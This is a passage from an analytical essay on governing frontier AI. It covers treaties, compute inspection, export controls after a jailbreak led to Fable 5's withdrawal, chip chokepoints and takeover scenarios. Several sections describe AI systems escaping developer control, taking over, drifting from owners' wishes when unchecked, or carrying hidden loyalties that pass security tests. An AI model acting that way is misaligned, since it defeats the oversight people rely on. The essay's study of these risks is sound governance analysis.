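Concentrating power in one institution also makes its failure more serious. Lobbyists have only one body to capture, and an institution built for one problem may not adapt to the next. The WTO's appeals body, for example, has not had enough judges to hear cases since December 2019, because the United States has blocked new appointments. One government would find it harder to disable many separate institutions.

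Cihon and colleagues warn that a badly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". A weak agency might block better ones, and its public failure could discredit later proposals. For example, governments could cite their membership of a global AI agency with 170 members and no inspectors as evidence that they were acting on AI. Cihon and colleagues therefore prefer a body with a manageable mandate that can adapt, and recommend watching whether existing institutions coordinate on their own before deciding whether to create one.

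The alternative is polycentric governance, in which several independent authorities adjust to one another with no higher authority above them. Its supporters say it lets governments experiment and copy what works. Separate trade agreements did eventually merge into the WTO, but that took decades.

Polycentric governance should work best where each participant's contribution is useful even if others contribute nothing. If Japan reports its AI incidents, other countries can learn from them even if Brazil doesn't report any. Polycentric governance works much less well where the least careful participant determines the result, as when one developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model. Cihon and colleagues also acknowledge that the real problem may be geopolitical, in which case neither design will help much until the great powers want an agreement.

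### Recognising one another's tests

Governments could start by accepting each other's safety tests. If Britain's AISI tested a model for hacking skills, American and European officials could use the results instead of repeating the work. The developer would save time, and each institute could concentrate on the tests it does best.

The United States, Britain and the EU could do this on their own, because the three leading developers are American and sell in all three places. If the United States stayed out, the others would struggle to get early access to the models that matter most. Institutes could still test Chinese open-weight models if China stayed out, as AISI did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but only after anyone could download them.

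Countries could recognize each other's AI safety tests, much as American and European regulators already rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories. An international network of government safety institutes has run joint AI tests since 2024, but a result in one country has no automatic legal effect in another. Recognition would also need a common minimum standard, or developers would choose the most lenient tester. Even with good tests, someone would still have to act on a bad result.

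### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a scheme with stronger enforcement. An international organisation would set minimum standards, check whether each country enforced them on its own developers, and certify the countries that did. National regulators would supervise the companies. Certified countries would refuse to import goods that depend on AI from uncertified countries or to sell them AI inputs such as specialised chips.

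This gives governments a reason to join even if they don't care much about safety, because they would lose customers and suppliers by staying out. The Montreal Protocol used the same method when it restricted trade in ozone-depleting substances with countries outside the treaty, and every country eventually joined. The Financial Action Task Force assesses countries' controls on money laundering and lists the countries that fall short. Governments often change their laws to get off the list.

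AI would be harder to police at the border. A customs officer can check whether a refrigerator contains a banned gas, but not whether someone used an uncertified model to design it. The rule would probably have to start with AI services themselves and a few products that obviously contain AI. It might also conflict with WTO requirements for equal treatment, unless members could justify the rule as a security measure.

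The certification scheme needs enough large markets and chip suppliers to make exclusion painful. If China stayed out, members would have to restrict trade with one of their largest suppliers, and many would look for exemptions. If the United States stayed out, members would have to give up the best models in the world and would have far fewer chips to withhold. I think few governments would accept that, so certification probably can't begin without the United States.

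### Promises that depend on other promises

A government that fears slowing down alone can promise to slow down on the condition that its rivals do too. In a prisoner's dilemma, two rivals, A and B, might get 1 each if both race and 3 each if both slow down. If A signs a treaty that binds it only once B has signed, A gets 1 if B refuses, as it would have anyway, and 3 if B joins, so signing carries no risk. The treaty still needs inspection and penalties because, after both have signed, either could get 4 by cheating.

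The Montreal Protocol had a condition of this type. It took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled substances, had ratified it. Negotiators couldn't copy that rule for AI because more than two-thirds of recent AI compute has gone to the United States. The same threshold measured in compute would bind the United States before China had agreed. A frontier AI treaty would have to name both countries among those that must ratify it before it takes effect.

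A treaty that takes effect only after certain named countries ratify it gives each of them a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 lists 44 such countries. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and thirty years later it is still not in force. Making a promise conditional on other countries joining protects a cautious government from being left behind, but if one major power refuses, the others have no duty to do anything.

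### Inspecting compute

Inspectors may be able to check training runs without reading the models. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes one way to do it:

1. AI chips store an occasional digital fingerprint of the weights they are training. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from the fingerprint.
2. The owner of the chips keeps a record of each large training run.
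3. Inspectors pick chips at random and check that their fingerprints match the record, by repeating small parts of the training on computers that both sides trust.

Random checks can be efficient. If a secret run uses a share *s* of the registered chips, the chance that *n* random checks all miss it is (1 − *s*)ⁿ. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and uses 10,000 of them, or 1%, for a forbidden run. Inspectors who check 300 chips at random have about a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 10,000.

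The calculation works only for chips that inspectors know about. A country that hid 10,000 chips from the register could train on them without the sampling detecting it. Inspectors would need to count chips as they leave the factory, which is feasible while few factories make the best ones. Counting will become harder if China makes more of its own chips. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips while it tried to build its own supply, though he thought it was many years behind.

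Developers, including Moonshot, also keep finding ways to train good models with less compute. A treaty that covered only the largest training runs would therefore miss increasingly capable models unless its members kept lowering the compute threshold.

The United States and China would both have to join any effective agreement, along with the main chip makers and other countries with large data centres. If China refused, American intelligence could still estimate its compute from chip sales, satellite pictures and electricity use, but would find it much harder to tell what the chips were doing. No country has yet opened its AI training to foreign inspectors, but rivals have accepted inspections of more dangerous technology. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia each to inspect the other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year. Even a good inspection system lasts only as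 long as both sides want it, however, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

A conditional treaty between the United States and China, with compute inspections and a joint body that could order a halt, would come closest to creating a controlling actor, but it would also require the most from both governments.

### Planning for failure

Governments can also prepare for disasters that prevention fails to stop. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that companies' safety frameworks concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect how different organisations would respond to one together. In the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, the victim was already responding before OpenAI knew of its own involvement.

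Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, which a public authority would run:

1. An independent panel writes scenarios, such as a model that escapes from its developer's systems but fails to improve itself.
2. Developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies file plans. Each says what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it has committed.
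3. The registry compares the plans and looks for gaps and conflicts.
4. The participants hold drills and use the results to improve the scenarios.

A developer might plan to stop a runaway agent by asking a cloud company to cut off its servers within an hour, while the cloud company plans to wait for a court order. The registry would reveal this conflict before anyone had to deal with a real runaway agent.

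Companies have little reason to join on their own, because they would bear the costs while everyone shared the benefits. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, public compute or access to government contracts. A company might also post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act as promised.

Mengesha supports the idea with experiments on climate cooperation, in which players invested much less in preventing a catastrophe when they didn't know how close it was. The analogy is helpful but incomplete, because a registry would show developers how others plan to respond but not how close a catastrophe is.

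The registry's main advantage is that one country could start it, or the United States and Britain together, and the members would benefit even if China stayed out. Nobody has tried this scheme, but the World Health Organization's rules already require countries to report certain health emergencies quickly. Mengesha notes that countries' ability to follow those rules lags behind their formal commitments. AI companies might likewise file impressive plans that they couldn't carry out, or treat a filed plan as proof that they were ready. Some plans would have to stay confidential because they would reveal weaknesses to attackers.

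Roytburg reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a more ambitious plan to the Security Council in September. Countries would first make small agreements they could all accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and finally a global alert system.

The United States and China could exchange some incident plans before they solve the verification problem, since neither would have to admit an inspector or give up a model. Their new channel is an obvious place to start. They could agree on a short list of events that each must report to the other, beginning with a model that has escaped its developer's control, and on how many hours each has to report them.

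## Could one government or company still take control?

Even if the United States and China never sign a treaty, one government or company might gain control. The three leading developers are all American, and the United States has a strong hold on the supply of advanced chips. In June 2026, US officials forced two of the world's best AI models offline in a single evening. A company might also use AI to speed up its own research and get so far ahead that its rivals could no longer challenge it.

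### How Washington took Fable 5 offline

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and a less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, to a few trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak for Fable, a way to get round its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day. At least five other companies also contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

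On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

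The order left American citizens free to use the models. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and Fable was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

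The two sides still disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said it could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as routine defensive work. In the company's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same software flaws. Amazon's report also included code for one attack, and every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write it.

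Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the problem. But it showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, and she also thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. If Anthropic's tests were right, withdrawing Fable did little to protect the public, because an attacker could have used Kimi instead.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos to a list of named organisations, but he reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By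 then, Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests. It had also promised officials earlier access to future models, along with staff and compute for testing them.

### A power with doubtful legal roots

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that immediately requires one company to get a licence for a particular export. Just Security, a legal site, says the Commerce Department had sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the June order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

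Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds two weaknesses in the order. The regulation that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in specific countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. It is also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Fable's users receive its answers but not its weights or code, and officials have traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

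The government could reply that a foreign laboratory might ask Fable a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of this. But the same regulator has said that potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more favorable to the government and calls its authority plausible. He suggests that some AI answers, such as help with a cyberattack, might themselves count as controlled technology. But he also points out that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law didn't already cover it. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

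Even if the order was lawful, it relied on a power over foreigners' access, not a power to stop an American company from training a model or selling it to Americans. Americans lost access to Fable only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreign users. If a developer could reliably check nationality, a similar order might not cut off its American customers.

Two Democratic and two Republican representatives objected to the way officials had acted and sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. They asked what evidence he had, who could restore access, and whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026).

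CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration’s Anthropic order* (2026) reports that some senators suspected a grudge against Anthropic was behind the order. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Senator Angus King said the administration's known dislike of Anthropic made him "a little skeptical". Sacks denied that the two disputes were connected, according to Fortune (2026). Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, thought the administration was right to treat hacking ability as a security matter, but worried that defenders would lose good tools.

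Jeffrey Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department in charge of export controls. He told a House committee in July that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also said that other departments had not reviewed it and didn't need to, S&P Global (2026) reports. The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that officials were increasingly making policy through private letters to single companies. Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a clear and fair process.

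### A request that was hard to refuse

OpenAI received no such order, but two White House offices, one for cyber security and one for science and technology, asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. Sam Altman told staff that officials were "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information. Quartz (2026) puts the first group at 20 partners.

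The preview began on 26 June. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default because it keeps good tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested the models, and OpenAI announced that it would release them to everyone on 9 July.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a green light from the administration. A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted". That is formally correct, because the president's June order on AI rules out mandatory licensing under its voluntary review. But OpenAI got the request less than two weeks after officials had forced its rival's models offline. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part in the voluntary review. An executive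 might reasonably conclude from this that refusing was risky.

### Who would give the orders?

The American government can therefore delay or withdraw an American company's closed model, at least until a court rules otherwise. To take control of AI development, it would have to use that power consistently, but nobody in Washington is clearly in charge of doing so.

In June the treasury secretary received Amazon's warning, the commerce secretary signed the letter, and two White House offices dealt with OpenAI. CAISI did the testing, although Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) notes that the president's June order gave it no role. The order assigned the benchmarking to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, says the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third.

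CAISI has only about 30 staff and less than $15 million a year, according to Gold's CNN report *'It feels like early COVID'*. In May the White House made it delete an announcement of its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and told it to stop communicating with the public. In September the Commerce Department and the White House science office were still competing for influence over AI policy, Axios reported in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026).

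A president could settle these quarrels quickly in a crisis, so they are a fairly weak reason to expect that the United States will never take control. Foreign developers are a bigger obstacle. Lutnick's letter worked because Anthropic is an American company with American managers whom a court could punish. He had no such power over Moonshot. To affect Moonshot's training, the United States has to restrict the company's access to chips.

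### Who holds the chip supply chain

The supply chain for advanced AI chips has several chokepoints, which are stages controlled by so few companies or countries that they can deny others the product.

| Stage | Who holds it | China's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon | ASML in the Netherlands, the only company that sells the most advanced kind | Older machines, and a prototype of the advanced kind |
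| Fabrication | TSMC in Taiwan, which makes nearly all the leading AI chips | SMIC, with lower output and more defects |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chip | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the US | CXMT, which is some years behind |
| Chip design | NVIDIA, followed by companies such as AMD and Google, all in the US | Huawei |

ASML's best machines print with extreme ultraviolet light, whose very short wavelength allows finer circuits. A factory without them can use an older machine to expose the same layer of a chip several times. This takes longer, and each extra step can introduce a defect, so the factory gets fewer working chips from each slice of silicon.

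The United States dominates only chip design, but it can put pressure on the other stages. Under its foreign direct product rule, it claims authority over some goods made abroad with American technology, and almost every advanced chip factory uses American equipment or software. Since October 2022 it has used its export rules to limit NVIDIA's sales to China and to stop TSMC making the most advanced AI chips for Chinese customers. ASML has never shipped an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. Reuters reported in 2020 that the Dutch government had licensed one sale in 2018 but let the licence lapse under American pressure. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of some older machines.

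The United States therefore depends on its allies. If the Dutch government let ASML sell its best machines to China, American officials could threaten to cut off ASML's supply of American parts, but a long dispute would damage the chip industry that both countries rely on. China can also retaliate. It refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals that many electronic devices need, and in 2025 it restricted their export during a trade dispute with the United States.

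### How far China has got round the controls

Chinese companies have obtained restricted chips in several ways. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. TSMC also made many chips that ended up with Huawei after a customer concealed who they were for. The US has also loosened its controls at times. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let NVIDIA sell China its H200, a powerful chip though not its newest.

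A company can also use chips without importing them. Until recently a Chinese developer could rent time on American chips in a Malaysian data centre and train its model over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule against this in mid-November. Companies now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026). The press release also shows how divided the American government is over AI, since the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule that BIS issued.

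The rule took effect on 19 November, so it is too early to know how well it works. Enforcement has been patchy. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule but said China had exploited such loopholes "for years", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026). S&P Global reported in July that BIS had not added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. Lawmakers are also asking whether officials mishandled an investigation into diverted chips involving NVIDIA, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

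Replacing the chips is taking China longer than smuggling or renting them. Kessler told Congress in 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, when NVIDIA was selling millions. Huawei has expanded since then, and Zhipu said in January 2026 that it had trained an image model entirely on Huawei chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype machine that produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government aimed to make one by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

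The controls have left Chinese developers with much less compute, but their best open-weight models still trail by only about half a year in dangerous skills. Better methods partly explain this. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute could match the rival's present model in about 27 months without more chips. Chinese developers have taken much less time than that, partly by learning from American models.

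For the United States to control AI development everywhere, Congress would have to let officials stop training as well as releases, and some office would need enough staff to know when to do so. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea would have to keep cooperating. Chip controls would have to tighten enough to put Chinese developers years behind before China could make enough good chips of its own. Even then, Washington could not withdraw the open-weight models already in circulation.

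China would have a harder time taking control, because it holds none of the four stages in the table. Seizing Taiwan might deprive the United States of chips, but it probably wouldn't give China a working supply, since TSMC's factories depend on foreign machines, parts and engineers. China would have to build its own supply chain and then overtake three American companies.

### Could a leader become impossible to catch?

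Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes another way one actor could take control. He defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for "complete world domination". An actor with that advantage could form a singleton, a single decision-making body at the global level, without anyone's permission.

Bostrom argued that whether one project could take control depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, compared with the gap between the leading projects. If the change takes a few days and the nearest rival is months behind, the leader finishes the change before the rival starts it. If it takes several years, multiple projects will probably go through it together.

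AI that does AI research could make the change happen faster. If a company builds a model that speeds up its research, it can build a better model sooner, and that model speeds up its research further. The first company to begin this process might pull away from the others.

Suppose a leader is six months ahead, and AI then triples its pace for a year. The table shows each developer's position in months of ordinary progress, counted from where the follower is now.

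| Time | Leader | Follower at its old pace | Follower that triples its pace after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| After 6 months | 24 | 6 | 6 |
| After 12 months | 42 | 12 | 24 |
| Gap after 12 months | | 30 | 18 |

If the follower keeps its old pace, it ends the year 30 months of ordinary progress behind the leader and falls further behind every month. If it triples its pace after six months, it ends the year 18 months of ordinary progress behind, a gap it can cover in six months at the new pace. It is then six months behind the leader in calendar time, as it was at the start.

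A follower that repeats the leader's acceleration after a delay stays the same amount of time behind. But the gap between their models at any moment is larger, because it equals the delay multiplied by the pace of progress. A one-week delay at triple the ordinary pace equals only three weeks of ordinary progress, while a six-month delay at ten times the ordinary pace equals five years. A five-year lead might be enough for the leader to break into its rivals' computers or develop weapons they couldn't defend against.

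Even with fast research, the leader can therefore take control only if its rivals can't copy the acceleration for a long time, or if it uses its lead before they copy it.

### How much does AI speed up AI research?

AI can help with only part of a research project. Suppose AI makes some of the work ten times faster and doesn't change the rest. To triple the overall pace, AI has to speed up about 74% of the work, measured by the time it used to take. If it speeds up only half, the pace rises by about 80%. Experiments may be the part that stays slow, because a training run takes a certain amount of compute however clever the researchers are.

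The evidence on whether compute limits AI research is mixed. In 2025, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI developers to study whether extra research labour could make up for scarce compute. One version of their model suggested that it could, but another, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, suggested that it could not. If compute is the limit, even a company with a million AI researchers would be held back by its supply of chips.

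People's impressions of how much AI helps them can also be wrong. When Anthropic surveyed 16 of its employees about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the median answer was that it had doubled their productivity. In an earlier METR trial, which used AI tools from early 2025, experienced programmers believed the tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. Models have improved a lot since then, so a slowdown now seems unlikely, but the trial is still a good reason to measure a company's progress directly rather than rely on what its staff report.

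The leading companies' results don't yet show any of them pulling far ahead. Anthropic lost its November lead in about a week, and Moonshot matched Mythos 5's hacking skills in only about five months. If AI is already speeding up research a great deal, it seems to be doing so at several companies at once, so none of them gains a large lead.

However, public models could give a misleading picture of how far ahead a company is. A company might keep its best research model to itself, so rivals couldn't rent it or train on its answers. It could keep selling weaker models while using the private one to do its research. Outsiders might see little sign of its growing lead until the company chose to use it.

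A shortage of chips could also prevent a follower from repeating the acceleration, because running thousands of AI researchers and their experiments requires compute. A Chinese developer might learn how Anthropic had tripled its pace and still be unable to do the same. State power and a runaway lead can reinforce each other in this way. American chip controls have not kept Chinese models far behind so far, but they might matter much more once AI systems do the work of researchers.

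### Scenarios in which power centralises

RAND, an American research organisation, described eight possible futures in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025). The report treats the centralisation of AI development as one of the main influences on who gains power. In the more centralised futures, the United States or one of its adversaries can gain a large advantage, while in the less centralised ones several states or companies become powerful. RAND also considers a future in which AI systems take control themselves.

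*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, is a more detailed scenario. An American company automates its research, while China combines its compute in one project but stays behind. The story has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing and its AI eventually takes over. In the other, the US government combines the leading companies' compute in one project, and a small committee of officials and executives ends up with enormous power.

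Scenarios like these can show how centralisation might happen, but not how likely it is. By late 2026 the United States had three leading companies instead of one, and China had not gathered its compute into one place. But officials had shown they would override a leading developer, which makes a government-run project easier to imagine than it was in 2025.

A company could gain control through a runaway lead only if AI made the company's research several times faster and rivals went many months without the method, the weights or enough chips. The company would also have to be willing to use its advantage against them. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to take over the world.

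Finally, the company would have to escape or win over its own government. In June, Anthropic took one of the best models in the world offline within hours of receiving a letter. Officials would have far more reason to intervene if they learned that an American company was about to gain a decisive advantage. Unless the company hid its lead or became too powerful to stop before officials noticed, the U.S. government would be more likely than the company to end up in control.

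## Is the world safer or more dangerous if nobody is in control?

If the US government took control of AI development, it could stop companies from racing, but a few officials would then hold enormous power. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey in which 272 AI experts rated 24 risks over three rounds and could read each other's reasons and change their answers. Competition between developers or states and the concentration of power both ranked in the top five for severity. Without new precautions, the experts gave competition a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and concentrated power an 18% chance. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or severe damage to democracy worldwide.

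With practical precautions, the estimates fell to 7% for competition and 11% for concentrated power, so experts may think competition is easier to fix. This evidence is fairly weak because the survey didn't specify the precautions, so each expert may have imagined different ones.

### Companies that nobody can stop

The AI researcher Andrew Critch has argued that a world with many AI powers could end in disaster even if no person or machine set out to cause one. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells the story of a "production web".

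Competing technology companies sell software that can do a manager's job. Firms that use it make decisions faster, so the others have to adopt it or fall behind. The automated firms trade more and more with one another in materials, construction and energy, and replace almost all their staff. They sell people cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that they are doing harm. Even their board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them happy. By the time everyone agrees something is wrong, people depend on these companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies keep using up farmland, water and air until people can no longer survive.

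Critch tells the story three times, with the same ending each time. In the second version, software replaces engineers before managers. In the third, banks automate too and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the automated companies and grow rich, and stricter countries then relax their rules or lose influence.

Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that reaches the same result whoever carries out each step. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. Different people may lead the way, and someone who wanders off will catch up. If AI development works like this, fixing or closing one company won't help much, because another will take its place. Critch would therefore reduce the competitive pressure on all the companies, and would also try to make each AI system safe.

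### Why would the owners' AI let this happen?

In the discussion that followed, other researchers objected that this scenario could happen only if AI doesn't do what its owners want. Shareholders want wealth they can use, and they also need to eat and breathe. An AI that did what they wanted would warn them about the shortage and work at least as hard to secure food and water as to build another factory.

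Critch answered that the problem is a failure of bargaining between firms. Suppose a company's automated chief executive meets regularly with the board to check that it is making the decisions they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to hold fewer, even after it warns that its decisions will then fit their wishes less well. Every board would prefer all companies to keep the meetings, but a company that keeps them alone falls behind, and competition law may prevent the boards from agreeing to keep them.

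Critch also thinks of alignment as a matter of degree. If an AI gets 99.99% of its decisions right and its errors are independent, it has practically no chance of making a million decisions without a mistake. The same is true of human managers, and companies survive because most mistakes are small and someone corrects them. Mistakes are more worrying if they build on one another, or if the board has stopped checking.

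The critics replied that an AI is clearly misaligned if it drifts away from its owners' wishes when they stop checking, so they would rather work on making AI faithful than on helping companies bargain. They also doubted that looking after people would cost a company much. One critic gave the example of a family that saves 95% of its income while most investors save 99%, with everyone earning the same return. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, the family's share of the world's wealth has fallen by about a third, but the family is nearly 7,000 times richer.

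A lot depends on how much growth a company loses by consulting people. Suppose automated companies grow by 30% a year. If board meetings reduce one company's growth to 29%, after 20 years it will be 14% smaller than a rival that skips them. If they reduce its growth to 15%, it will be 91% smaller. The critics expect the loss to be tiny. Critch expects it to be large enough to matter over time, though perhaps too small at any moment to alarm a regulator. There is little evidence either way, because hardly any companies run without human managers.

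Governments might also intervene. One critic pointed out that a few great powers control much of the world economy, and that they have regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons far less serious than human extinction. In the critic's view, leaders with honest AI advisers would learn of the danger in time and would be few enough to make a deal, much as they have so far avoided nuclear war. Critch replied that the change might be too subtle to make them negotiate. A business culture focused only on growth could spread within one country and make it stronger, and a rival country would then copy it.

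In 2021, Critch's personal guess was that such a race between cultures had at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction this century. He put the chance of a single power taking over the world at about 3% at most.

American officials took Fable 5 offline quickly, which gives the critics some support. But they were responding to a sudden alarm about one company's product. They have shown much less ability to respond to slow change across a whole economy, which is what Critch describes.

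### Losing influence little by little

Jan Kulveit and his co-authors made a related argument in 2025 about what they call gradual disempowerment. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. A company needs workers, and a government needs taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work, a government could raise most of its money by taxing AI companies and would have less reason to listen to voters. AI could also produce much of what people read and watch, which might make it harder for them to organise against the change. As people lost influence in one area, they would lose it more easily in the others.

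Kulveit and his co-authors say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this, and that getting each AI system to do what its designers intend would not be enough. An AI that faithfully serves a ministry might help it manage without the public. Oil-rich countries are a rough precedent, because some of their governments live on oil revenue and give citizens little say. Norway is an exception, since it was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

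Putting one actor in charge of AI might not prevent gradual disempowerment. That actor could slow automation without losing ground to a rival, which a company or country can't do today. But rivalry is one reason governments have needed their people, who served in their armies and paid for them. A world authority that ran on AI would have no rivals to defend against, and might need the public even less than a national government does.

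Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that every feedback loop in this scenario makes things worse and that people hardly resist. In reality, people who expect to lose their jobs or political influence will organise. Expectations alone can change events, as when a rumour that a bank will fail leads customers to withdraw their money, which makes the bank fail. Jedlička therefore expects AI's course to branch or even reverse, and thinks the most serious disruption may come before advanced AI arrives, from conflict over it.

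Jedlička expects people to fight back, which is a good objection to any forecast of a smooth decline. Illinois, for example, passed its frontier AI law despite the president's opposition to state rules. But resistance works best while institutions still need people, since a strike can't hurt a company that has no workers. People are likely to resist, but they may lose if they start too late.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more optimistic. It argues that sudden dangers such as coups deserve attention first, because a slow danger gives people time to understand it and powerful AI could help them respond. That may be a reasonable priority, but understanding a problem doesn't ensure that anyone solves it. Governments have known about climate change for decades and have struggled to cut emissions, partly because each country would rather have others make the cuts.

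### What could go wrong with one controller

A single controller could also make a mistake that affects everyone. Suppose any developer has a 10% chance of overlooking a serious flaw in its AI. If the whole world relies on one developer, there is a 10% chance that all of the world's advanced AI has the flaw. With three developers whose errors are independent, there is a 27% chance that at least one has a flawed system but only a 0.1% chance that all three do.

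Having several developers therefore makes it more likely that at least one system will fail, but less likely that they all will. This makes the world safer if the sound systems can make up for the flawed one, and more dangerous if one flawed system can do worldwide damage by itself. But real developers' errors are not fully independent, so having three developers gives less protection than these numbers imply.

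A controller might also use AI to seize power or to keep it. An ordinary coup needs the help of many people, and some of them may refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners failed to take power partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that AI could remove this protection in several ways:

- A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to that leader.
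- The leaders of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that pass security tests, and an army might then deploy them.
- A few people could get exclusive access to AI that is better than any human being at strategy, hacking and weapons design.

Rival developers are the best protection against one group having exclusive access to the strongest AI, because a legislature or another company could turn to an AI of similar strength. They help less against a leader who replaces soldiers with AI, since the leader could buy it from several companies. Secret loyalties could arise at any developer, so more developers means more potential plotters, though each would probably control fewer systems. Davidson and his co-authors recommend auditing AI for hidden loyalties, giving more than one group access to the strongest systems, and using several independent suppliers for critical government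 systems. Governments couldn't use several suppliers if all AI came from one project.

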